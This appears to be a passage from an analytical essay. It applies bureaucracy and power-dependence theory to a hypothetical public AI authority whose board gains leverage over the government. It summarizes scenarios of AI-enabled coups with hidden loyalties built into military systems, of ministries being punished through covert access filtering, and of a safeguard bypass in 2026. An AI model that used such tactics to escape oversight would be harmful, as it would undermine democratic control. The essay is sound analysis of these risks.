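The economist Earl Thompson suggested paying by the unit in a 1973 review of Niskanen's book. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, explains how it would work. If the bureau offers 166.7 units, the sponsor pays 33.3 for each, which is what the last unit is worth to the sponsor. The bureau would receive 5,556, far less than its costs, and would have to offer fewer units. The sponsor can do this without knowing anything about the bureau's costs.

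Conybeare also thinks Miller and Moe chose the wrong benchmark for the socially best output, putting it at 83.3 units rather than 100. Both figures are well below 166.7.

Actual bargaining probably falls between the last two rows of the table. A bureau learns about its sponsor's wishes from past decisions, but committee members and their priorities change, while the bureau's wish for more money stays obvious. Miller and Moe conclude that a legislature that keeps losing this game is failing to use its powers.

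Niskanen's book offered a reason a legislature might fail to use them. Legislators seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, so the members who oversee a bureau tend to want more of its output than their colleagues do. The committee brings a budget to the full legislature for a yes-or-no vote, and the majority accepts any budget that is slightly better than none. When Miller and Moe added a committee like this to their model, they got Niskanen's 166.7 units again, however the committee dealt with the bureau. This result required very uneven demand, with the top third of legislators accounting for two thirds of it and the middle third for the rest.

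In this version, the committee makes the all-or-nothing offer, and the bureau benefits. If legislators with data centers in their districts filled the committee that oversaw the AI authority, the authority might become too large without deceiving anyone on the committee. A bureau can also end up too small. If almost all the demand for its service comes from committee members, the rest of the legislature values the service so little that it refuses budgets worth paying for.

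### Slack instead of size

Friedman doubts that a sensible official would want a large budget. He imagines two bureaucrats, Abe and Bernie. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Most people would rather be Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made this objection in 1974. They argued that managers value the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of producing the promised output. This difference is often called slack, and Niskanen calls it the discretionary budget. Officials usually cannot take it as pay, but they can spend it on extra staff, better offices or an easier working life.

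Niskanen at first failed to see the importance of this criticism, and later apologized for this. In the obituary *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, his former student Weimer (2013) recalls evening seminars in the mid-1970s at which Niskanen was plainly troubled by his own result. In the usual case, his model predicted bureaus that produced too much but wasted nothing, which did not match what he had seen in government.

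The 1975 article let officials care about both output and slack. If S stands for slack, the official's satisfaction is proportional to Qᵐ × Sⁿ, where m and n measure how much each one matters to the official's income and comforts. With the 1968 figures, the output that gives the most satisfaction is

Q = 166.7 × (m + n) / (m + 2n)

If the bureau cares only about output, n is zero and it produces 166.7 units with no slack, as before. If it cares only about slack, m is zero and it produces 83.3 units, the best amount for the sponsor, but it charges 13,194 for work that costs 7,986 and keeps the difference of 5,208 as slack. If it cares about both equally, it produces 111.1 units and has slack of 4,630.

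By 1996 Niskanen had dropped the assumption that officials maximize their total budgets, and assumed instead that they maximize slack. He thought his own background might have misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have a stronger reason than most officials to want that service to grow. He still allowed for zealots, officials devoted to their bureau's output, and counted himself as a zealot for efficiency, but he believed zealots usually lose.

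The revised account is more relevant to autonomy than the original. Overseers can threaten a bureau with closer inspection, but the bureau can gain some independence by sharing its slack with them, for example by placing jobs and contracts in their districts. In return, they let it spend the rest as it likes.

Legislators have little reason to refuse such a deal, because careful oversight takes time from work for their own districts, while taxpayers everywhere share the savings. The average member of the US House represents about 1/435 of the nation's taxpayers. In Niskanen's simple model, this makes the excess cost of public services about 21 times what it would be if the member's own district received all the savings. He thought the real figure was probably much lower, since party leaders reward members for some oversight.

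The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a different account of what officials want, which he called bureau-shaping. Most of a large budget often passes through an agency to contractors, benefit recipients or other public bodies. Senior officials gain little from that money and may find it only a burden to manage. Dunleavy argued that they would rather do interesting policy work with able colleagues in a small, prestigious office close to ministers. They will therefore try to reshape their bureaus by handing routine work to other organizations, even if the budget shrinks. This would help explain why Britain's senior civil servants put up little resistance when the government moved most routine work into separate executive agencies after 1988.

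On this view, the AI authority's board might not want the largest possible budget. It might keep the decisions about who uses the system and pay contractors to build and run the data centers. That would make the board's work more pleasant, but the board would depend on the contractors.

### How the model has fared in tests

If a bureau already takes everything the sponsor will pay, it cannot pass on a rise in its costs. Suppose the 75 in Niskanen's cost formula rises to 85. Output falls from 166.7 units to 153.3, and the budget falls from 19,444 to 18,911. The model therefore predicts that spending on a public service falls when the service becomes more expensive to provide. In the model, demand for the service is elastic (its price elasticity is above one).

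Thomas McGuire checked this prediction in 1981 against existing studies of public spending. Conybeare reports that only six of the 19 elasticities in three of those studies were above one. For most services, spending rose with costs. McGuire also derived a prediction about how public employment responds to wages, and the existing research did not support that either.

McGuire suggested that the problem might lie in the evidence, because most of the studies covered local governments, whose sponsors know more and take a larger part in budget decisions than a national legislature does. Conybeare thought it more likely that Niskanen overestimated the bureaus' bargaining power. Both explanations imply that the model fails when the sponsor is well informed and active.

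Niskanen read the evidence more favorably and saw support in Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon's 1972 study of American state and local spending. Conybeare cites the same study against him, with exceptions for local education and for health and hospitals. Niskanen conceded that these results could not settle the matter, because nobody knew how elastic the public's own demand was.

Niskanen's own tests looked for overspending. The most ambitious used the 20 presidential elections from 1896 to 1972. A 10 percent rise in real federal spending per person over a four-year term went with a loss of about 0.8 percent of the vote for the incumbent party's candidate, and a similar rise in federal revenue went with a loss of about 1.4 percent. If government had been spending less than voters wanted, higher spending should have helped that party. The losses may show that voters disliked paying taxes,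 but they give little evidence about whether bureaus or politicians caused the overspending. Niskanen acknowledged that none of the available tests could separate the two causes.

Niskanen considered evidence from school districts in Oregon and New York the strongest support for his theory. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied districts there in which the school board proposes a budget, voters accept or reject it, and a fixed base budget takes effect if they reject it. According to Niskanen, districts whose base budget was too small to keep the schools open spent about 15 percent more per pupil than the others. Miller and Moe agree that school boards fit the model unusually well, because the boards control what appears on the ballot and a large electorate cannot bargain with them.

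The evidence on what officials gain from growth is weaker. A 1989 study by Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that officials' salaries were only loosely related to the size and growth of their bureaus' budgets. Niskanen gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning budget maximization. Weimer calls the model's overall empirical record "mixed".

### Overspending without defiance

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor and the bureau agree on what the bureau should do. The bureau provides the service the sponsor wants, but in larger amounts or at a higher price than a well-informed sponsor would accept. It does not pursue a policy that elected officials oppose, so it is autonomous only in how much it spends and what it spends its slack on.

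Threatening to stop work would also give the bureau little leverage in a policy dispute. When the sponsor is paying the full value of the service, it loses nothing if the work stops, while the bureau loses its entire budget. Niskanen also lists three advantages for the sponsor, which are that elected officials can inspect the bureau, reject its budget and replace its managers. His favorite remedy in 1968 was to give the sponsor another advantage by letting bureaus compete and moving work to whichever performed best. He complained that reformers were doing the opposite by merging bureaus with similar tasks.

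Slack can still give an agency some independence. Money that overseers do not know about can pay for projects they have not approved, including small experiments like those Carpenter's bureau chiefs used to build their reputations. But this independence lasts only while overseers find inspection more trouble than it is worth, and a thorough audit or a hostile new committee could end it within a year.

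The model would probably describe the AI authority's budget requests well. Few legislators could judge how much computing power the system needed, so the board could easily persuade them to pay for too much. But overspending on data centers would not stop a new majority from changing the board's rules. If the majority could refuse the board's terms and lose only the use of the system, it would have the same powers over the authority as over any other expensive agency. The model does not cover cases in which refusing would leave the sponsor worse off than if it had never had the service.

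## Autonomy grounded in control of decisive AI

A ministry that has never used the AI authority's system can do without it. After ten years of relying on the system, the ministry may have closed its old offices and let its analysts go, so losing the system would leave it worse off than if the authority had never existed. The authority's board then has power over the ministry, even if nobody there admires the board and everyone knows what the system costs. This is material leverage, the power that comes from controlling something others need or fear, whatever they think of its holder.

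### Power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, a classic sociology paper, Emerson (1962) objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship, in which one side has power because the other depends on it.

Two things determine how much A depends on B. Dependence grows with how much A wants something that B can provide or block. It shrinks as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, after counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

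Pab = Dba

The same holds in reverse (Pba = Dab). A home builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants the house and no one else will lend the money, but the lender needs borrowers too. The lender's advantage is its power over the builder minus the builder's power over it. The armed forces likewise depend on the AI authority if its system matters to the country's defense and no other supplier could match it. But the board depends on the legislature for money and on its engineers for their work. The board has the advantage only if the state is the more dependent of the two.

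In Emerson's account, power that comes from dependence in one matter can extend to others. Someone who depends on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into crime. A board that ministries need for network defense could likewise use that need to win a dispute over its members' terms. Its power would stay hidden until it demanded something the ministries did not want to give.

In this account, lopsided relationships tend to be unstable because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker side then tries to reduce it. The ministries could do this by learning to want less from the system, finding another supplier, making the board want something from them, or acting together. Emerson thought prestige worked well for making the stronger side care about the relationship, because it is easy to give and many people prize it. Acting together is like forming a union.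 If the tax office and the army bargain separately, the board can manage without either of them for a while, but if they bargain together, it may lose its whole budget.

The weaker side can also adapt by changing its values until it minds obeying less, though this leaves the balance of power as it was. Officials who have worked under the board's conditions for years might come to think them sensible, and an observer could mistake this for free agreement.

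Emerson reported that two experiments supported the theory. People conformed more to a group when they wanted more of what it offered, and less when other groups would accept them. The theory comes mainly from research on small groups, so applying it to a government and its agency is partly an analogy.

### Power in law and power in fact

Emerson used the word authority for power that a group supports and therefore limits. A dean can make a professor turn in grades on time because the other professors back the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car. If the AI authority refused to help a minister spy on critics, courts and other ministries would probably support it. If it threatened to suspend the army's access unless legislators extended the terms of the authority's members, it could rely only on the army's dependence.

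In economics, Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006) makes a similar distinction between de jure power, which political institutions such as constitutions and electoral systems allocate, and de facto power, which comes from force, bribery, lobbying or a group's ability to act together. A group that loses de jure power has a reason to acquire more de facto power.

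Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and freed slaves gained the vote, but the economy still relied on repression and cheap labor. The old elite kept its wealth, education and ability to organize. It blocked a plan to give land to former slaves, then used literacy tests and poll taxes to take away their vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson represent this with a model of a few landowners and many workers. Democracy gives the workers extra power, and the landowners can spend money to increase their own. If democracy adds 10 units to the workers' power, and each $1 million the landowners spend adds 2 units to their own power, the landowners spend $5 million more under democracy than they would without it. Their chance of getting their way is then exactly the same. The workers do not spend money to increase their power in response because there are too many of them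 to organize.

The exact offset is a special case. In a fuller model from *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008), the extra spending may offset the change in law only partly.

Like the Southern landowners, the AI authority's board is a small group that can agree on a response more easily than a legislature or the public can. If the legislature repealed the members' fixed terms, the board would have a new reason to make ministries depend on its system. The Southern order collapsed only after machines replaced cotton pickers, many Black workers moved north, and the civil rights movement and the federal government intervened. These changes reduced both the landowners' gains from control and their means of keeping it. A legislature that wanted to rein in the AI authority might likewise have to reduce the ministries' reliance on the system while it changed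 the statute.

### Three forms of material leverage

The simplest way for the board to use its position is to withhold a service the state relies on. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a few companies might do this if they came to supply a large share of the world's cognitive labor. They could deny access to critical applications to harm a firm they disliked, or to disrupt a whole country as a national strike does. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario, and says it depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors. A public board could do the same to a ministry on a smaller scale without obviously breaking the law, for example by suspending access during a long safety review.

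The board might also use the system against the people who are supposed to control it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, warns about officials or executives who gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in cyber offense, weapons development, persuasion and strategic planning. In one scenario, an official who heads a centralized American AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and builds hidden loyalty to himself into the military's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the official's robots surround the White House.

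That is a coup, which goes well beyond an agency's autonomy. Less dramatic uses would matter more for the AI authority. The board could use its system to find legal weaknesses in a bill to curb its power, or to plan a campaign against a hostile legislator. It might not have to do any of this, because legislators might leave it alone if they knew it could.

Finally, the board could stop needing what its overseers provide. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* makes this argument about whole states, which now rely on their citizens to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. If AI systems produced most economic output, and so most tax revenue, governments would have less reason to invest in their people. On a smaller scale, an authority that could sell its system's services and have the system do its engineers' work would lose little from a budget cut or a strike. The board would then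 depend less on the state, which would shift the balance between them just as if the state had come to depend more on the board.

Caughey and colleagues quote the economist Anthony Downs's rule that a bureau survives only if it keeps showing its worth to some group with influence over the resources it needs. An authority that supplied its own resources would be an exception, but one that could only withhold its service would still need next year's budget.

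### When refusing has a cost

In Niskanen's original model, the sponsor's payoff from refusing is zero. Suppose instead that it is a loss of H, or −H, either because the sponsor has given up its older ways of doing the work or because the bureau can harm it. Niskanen did not consider this case, and the extension below is only an illustration that uses his figures for value and cost.

The sponsor now accepts any budget up to the value of the output plus H:

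B = 200Q − 0.5Q² + H

The budget must still cover the cost, 75Q + 0.25Q². As before, the bureau's head wants the largest possible budget. Output therefore rises until the budget just covers the cost, or until output reaches 200 units, where one more unit is worth nothing to the sponsor.

| Cost of refusing (H) | Output | Budget | Cost of the output | Left for the bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
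| 2,000 | 181.4 | 21,826 | 21,826 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Until H reaches 5,000, the bureau spends everything it can extract on producing more. Beyond that point, more output would not bring in a larger budget, so the bureau can spend the money from any further increase in H on its own ends. When H is 10,000, the sponsor pays 30,000 for units worth 20,000 to it. This leaves the sponsor 10,000 worse off than if it had never created the bureau, but refusing to pay would be just as bad.

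A bureau that wanted slack rather than size, as Niskanen later assumed, would produce 83.3 units whatever the value of H. Its slack would be 5,208 plus H, or 15,208 when H is 10,000.

The bureau could also ask for policies it prefers instead of money. Suppose it supplies 100 units for 10,000, which leaves the sponsor with a gain of 5,000. If H is zero, the sponsor will accept rules it dislikes as long as they cost it no more than 5,000. If H is 10,000, that limit rises to 15,000. The AI authority could therefore use its position to defend its own decisions about who may use the system, as well as to overspend.

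H would be close to zero when the authority opened, because the ministries would still have their old methods, and it would rise as they abandoned them. After a break with the board, H would fall again as the ministries rebuilt.

If the sponsor refused, the board would lose its entire budget, so the cause of the harm also matters. The board doesn't need to threaten harm that follows automatically from losing the service. If the board had to inflict the harm itself, the sponsor could reasonably doubt that the board's members would attack their own government over a budget.

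### Whether Carpenter's theory already covers the case

The AI authority may seem to be just an extreme case of what Carpenter calls uniqueness, since politicians would have no alternative to a board that had the only system of its kind.

But Carpenter also requires support from many parts of society, and the capability could make the board unique without giving it that support. Emerson's two variables help explain why Carpenter's agencies needed both uniqueness and support. Politicians may be unable to get a service elsewhere and still not want it. In the forest case, ranchers, scientists and women's clubs gave legislators a reason to want what Pinchot wanted.

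An agency with few rivals can still be weak. Caughey and colleagues cite Adler's 2012 study of the US Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers, which worked in the American West in the early nineteenth century, when the region had few other institutions. The corps gained some autonomy by managing what politicians learned about the distant territories, but lost it once the political mood changed.

If a board controlled a decisive AI system, the government would need the board to do the state's own work. The army would need the system even if no voter had heard of the board.

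The objection is still partly right, because the AI authority would have a reputation too. It would need a good one to get its statute and its first data center, and satisfied users in the ministries could form a coalition behind it. Using its leverage would put that support at risk. If its board cut off the tax office to win an argument, for example, it would lose many supporters. The authority might do better to rely on its reputation and keep its leverage in reserve, but then outsiders would struggle to tell which was protecting it.

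| | Reputation and coalitions | Monopoly and hidden costs | Control of decisive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency has | Many groups believe that only it can solve a problem | It is the only supplier and the only one that knows the cost | It controls a capability that the state needs or fears |
| Why politicians give way | Opposing it would lose them votes | They would rather overpay than go without | Refusing would leave them worse off than before they had the service |
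| What the agency gains | Freedom to make policy | A larger budget or more slack | Potentially both |
| Whether it needs public approval | Yes, from varied groups | No | No |
| What could end its autonomy | Scandal, a rival or the loss of allies | An audit, a rival or a sponsor that sets the terms | A substitute, or control of something the system needs |
| Example | Pinchot's Forest Service | School boards in Oregon | The imagined AI authority |

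### The argument and its weak points

The claim that control of AI could free an agency from political control has four premises:

1. An agency stays autonomous as long as preventing, reversing or punishing its actions would cost others more than they are willing to pay.
2. If its autonomy comes from its reputation, those costs depend on beliefs that others can withdraw.
3. If it controls a decisive capability, those costs stay high whatever others believe about it.
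4. An AI authority could control a decisive capability.

If all four are true, the usual political checks, such as appointments, budgets and statutes, would be weaker against an AI authority than against an agency that relies on its reputation.

The premise that autonomy depends on how hard it is to interfere adapts Caughey and colleagues' definition. Part of the difficulty is getting two chambers to agree, so an agency can be safe because its opponents are divided. Caughey and colleagues add that the speed and scope of a reversal matter. A rule that the legislature overturns after three years stays in force until then, and a court that strikes down one decision leaves an agency mostly free. Slow reversal would help the AI authority by giving it time to make more ministries dependent on it.

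That definition also requires an agency to have its own aims, so a board that took its aims from the generals would not be autonomous, however much the country needed its system.

The premise about reputation is the easiest to defend, because a reputation consists of beliefs, and beliefs can change. Carpenter insists that lasting reputations rest on real ability, so politicians cannot destroy one just by attacking it, but an agency can still lose its supporters while its abilities stay the same.

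The most doubtful claim is that leverage works whatever others believe. Legislators act on what they think would happen if they defied the board. If they wrongly think the system is dispensable, they will repeal the board's statute and discover the consequences afterward, so the board's leverage will not have protected it. If they overestimate the system's importance, the board can bluff, and its autonomy then depends on beliefs after all. It would be safer to claim only that legislators must believe they need the capability, whether or not they like or trust the board. An outage that stopped tax payments for two days would do more to convince them of this than anything the board could tell them.

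Leverage also has an upper limit. In the extended example, the bureau can never take more than the value of its output plus H. If the board kept raising its demands, the legislature would eventually be better off breaking with it, and some legislators would accept great harm to avoid being ruled by an unelected board.

### What the capability would have to be like

Whether an AI authority could hold a decisive capability depends partly on what kind of body it is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The plan includes a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to approve or forbid the training of larger models and certain uses of them inside the project. The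 board could stop the project, but it would not operate the system. It would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, partly to avoid concentrating power. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line between safety and strategy is not sharp and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the study's scope.

A regulator would be even further from the AI authority. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes plans for a body similar to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms, which gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Like the FDA, such a watchdog would have power that a change in the law could end.

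The "US National Project" described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025) is a closer match for this kind of autonomy. In it, the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Having the best system would not by itself give the government a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher list turning a lead in AI into such an advantage among the project's difficult challenges, along with preventing authoritarian power grabs.

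The board's capability would have to meet four conditions to be decisive. First, it must be exclusive, meaning that the state cannot get a comparable system from a company, an ally or another agency. If a company sold something nearly as good, a ministry that refused the board's terms would lose only the small difference between the two systems.

The board must also be able to use the capability to varying degrees. A threat to shut down the power grid would be useless in a dispute over staff pay, because few people would believe it and carrying it out would unite the country against the board. A threat to move a ministry's requests to the back of the queue is more believable, and carrying it out is harder to punish because the board can call it a technical decision.

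The capability must be hard to replace after a break. A system can be the only one of its kind today and still have a substitute within a month. The government might also try to seize the system, and if new managers could have everything running the next morning, the leverage would pass to them.

Lastly, the system must not depend on inputs that others control, such as chips, electricity, money and skilled staff. By Emerson's equation, anyone who controls something the board cannot do without has power over the board.

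A board may find it hard to keep exclusive control of decisive AI while staying independent of its suppliers. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of organizations that can build leading systems, but those costs also make the board depend on whoever pays for its chips and electricity. A cheap system would free the board from its funders, but others could then afford to build one too, unless the board kept its methods secret.

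## Whether AI capability can be decisive in an agency's hands

As far as is publicly known, no public body operates its own leading AI model. The strongest models belong to private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so most of the evidence on whether an AI authority could hold a decisive capability comes from them.

The nearest thing to a public project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy describes in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as an initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. It relies on Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, which are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The department also plans to develop science models with companies, national laboratories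 and universities and to let anyone download them, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026). Those models would give nobody power over a ministry, because every ministry could download them.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, is harder to rule out because some of its best tools are secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skill to test the top models for dangerous abilities, but AI companies own those models.

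Evidence from AI companies has limits. These companies need customers and investors, so they have reasons to release a strong model soon after building it. A board that did not depend on sales could withhold its best system for longer, though without competitors it might fall behind. Also, no government has yet relied on an AI company for ten years.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Claude Mythos Preview had the best-measured lead of 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April and judged it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at attacking software. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws (90 percent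 confidence interval, three to thirteen months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months).

A model's lead over the trend differs from its lead over a rival. On these figures, the two models were about four months of ordinary progress apart, and their intervals overlap.

The lead was also narrow. Exploiting a flaw is a different skill from finding one, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also jumped. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relates a calculation by Ramez Naam that, in general ability, the model took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to just ahead of it. Another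 commentator, Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that the calculation meant much.

A ministry that could not buy from any company could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, so these models set a minimum for its refusal payoff. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far they trail the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the institute's latest figures.

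| What the estimate compares | Open-weight models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can train for the public ones. Some open models, however, follow closely behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company MoonshotAI announced Kimi-K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 tests MoonshotAI published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the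 US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gives the comparison.

How much a six-month lag matters depends on what a ministry does with the system. A tax office needs software good enough to check returns. If last spring's best model could do that, an open-weight model can probably do it by autumn, and the tax office would lose little by refusing the board's terms. A network defender needs to be at least as good as the attackers, who also improve, so a system six months behind may remain inadequate even though the lag never grows. The AI authority could therefore have lasting leverage over the armed forces and the intelligence services but very little over most of the government.

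The law might also give the board a monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the American Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defense. A president might use it to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project, which would in effect ban rival domestic models. Whether the act allows this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Even if it does, the board would owe its monopoly to a president who could give the same computing power to someone else.

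### Giving access by degrees

The companies have shown that a developer can do much more than switch its system on or off.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group under a program called Project Glasswing, so that its members could secure their own software before others gained the same abilities. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the group as a few major technology companies. The program included up to $100 million in credits for using the models. Similarly, OpenAI said in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first give the strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

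A developer can also give the same user a stronger or weaker model from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two models it released in June, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else, which share the same underlying model. With Fable 5, smaller AI systems check each request and pass any that looks like a possible attack to an older, weaker model. Anthropic set these filters to catch many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

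The AI authority could do the same to its ministries. It might give the army the full system, the tax office a filtered one, and a ministry that had quarreled with the board a more heavily filtered one. Officials in that ministry would see more refusals and weaker answers, but they would struggle to prove that the board was punishing them, since filters meant only for safety cause the same problems. An AI authority would meet this condition more easily than the other three.

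Restricting access to a model is easier than keeping it restricted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic went from letting only a handful of organizations use a model of this class to selling a version to the public in less than three months. A company loses sales while it waits, whereas the board would lose nothing by waiting and might lose influence by opening access.

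### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reported that Google had also made progress, though less.

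Few capabilities would be more valuable to an intelligence service than reading other people's protected messages, so this is as close as the public evidence comes to a decisive capability. But it was not exclusive, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. Both pointed out that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

A capability like this also loses value as organizations adopt better encryption. After the companies reported the weaknesses, the government urged everyone to speed up the move to the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. Each organization that moves leaves fewer messages that anyone can read, apart from those someone has already recorded. A board that reported such a discovery to ministers would start the same process. If it kept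 the discovery secret, the capability would last longer, but the board could hardly bargain with it, because even a hint would send the ministries looking for better encryption.

The government's position was weaker than this suggests, because it learned of the weaknesses from the companies. It asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The companies' statement defended the research and described restricted access and tighter security, but did not mention a pause. An AI authority could know what its system had discovered for months before anyone else had reason to ask.

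### Chips, power and people

The board would have great difficulty meeting the last condition, independence from other people's inputs. Anthropic itself offers its models partly through the data centers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A few companies design the specialized chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the large cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When computing power is scarce, whoever allocates it has power over the board.

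Some of these suppliers would be outside the government's control as well as the board's. If a foreign chipmaker cut off the country, the board and the ministries would both suffer, which would not help elected officials control the board. To do that, they could use an input that they control and the board cannot replace, such as money, land, a power connection or the right to import chips.

The board could preserve its monopoly only by holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on guarded machines, and the state could send officials to wherever those machines are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can control models only at certain chokepoints, and that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

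Officials who took over the building would still need people who could run the system. This would help the board only if its engineers stayed loyal to it, or if the system could do their work.

The ministries would also need time to switch systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some of the best engineers and AI systems in the world, are giving themselves until the first half of 2027 to replace one vulnerable component, starting with the most critical systems. A ministry that had built its offices around the AI authority's system would probably need much longer. If a substitute were six months behind but moving to it took two years, the board's leverage would last about two years. The usual estimates of AI leads can therefore greatly understate how long an established supplier remains hard to replace.

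### The withdrawal of June 2026

What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the main counterexample to the idea that a leading model gives its holder power over the state. Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received an order under export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

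Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found they could identify the same flaws. The company complied with the order but said it disagreed with it.

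On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and general access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, a dedicated team for joint research and significant computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

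The company with the strongest cyber model available gave way to the government within hours and then made concessions. The model gave it no visible leverage.

The case is a poor test of what happens once a state depends on a system, though. The models were three days old, so hardly anyone could have reorganized an office around them, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. In the extended Niskanen model, the government's cost of refusing, H, was close to zero. Most of the disruption fell on Anthropic and its customers. A government that switched off the AI authority after ten years would disrupt its own network defenses and tax collection.

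Export controls would do little to help a state stop its own AI authority. The board's users would be domestic ministries, and it would know who they were, so it could shut out foreigners and keep operating. Stopping the whole service would take an order from a minister, and the legislature wrote the board's statute to prevent ministers from giving such orders. A government may therefore find it legally easier, and much faster, to stop a private company than its own board.

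The board would be physically easier to stop, because its machines sit in the country and run on the country's electricity. But ministers would seldom want the system off. They would want someone else in charge of it, as when the government reopened Mythos 5 to organizations it approved. Anthropic's staff did that work for the government in June, and nobody has yet tried to run a leading model without the cooperation of the people who built it.

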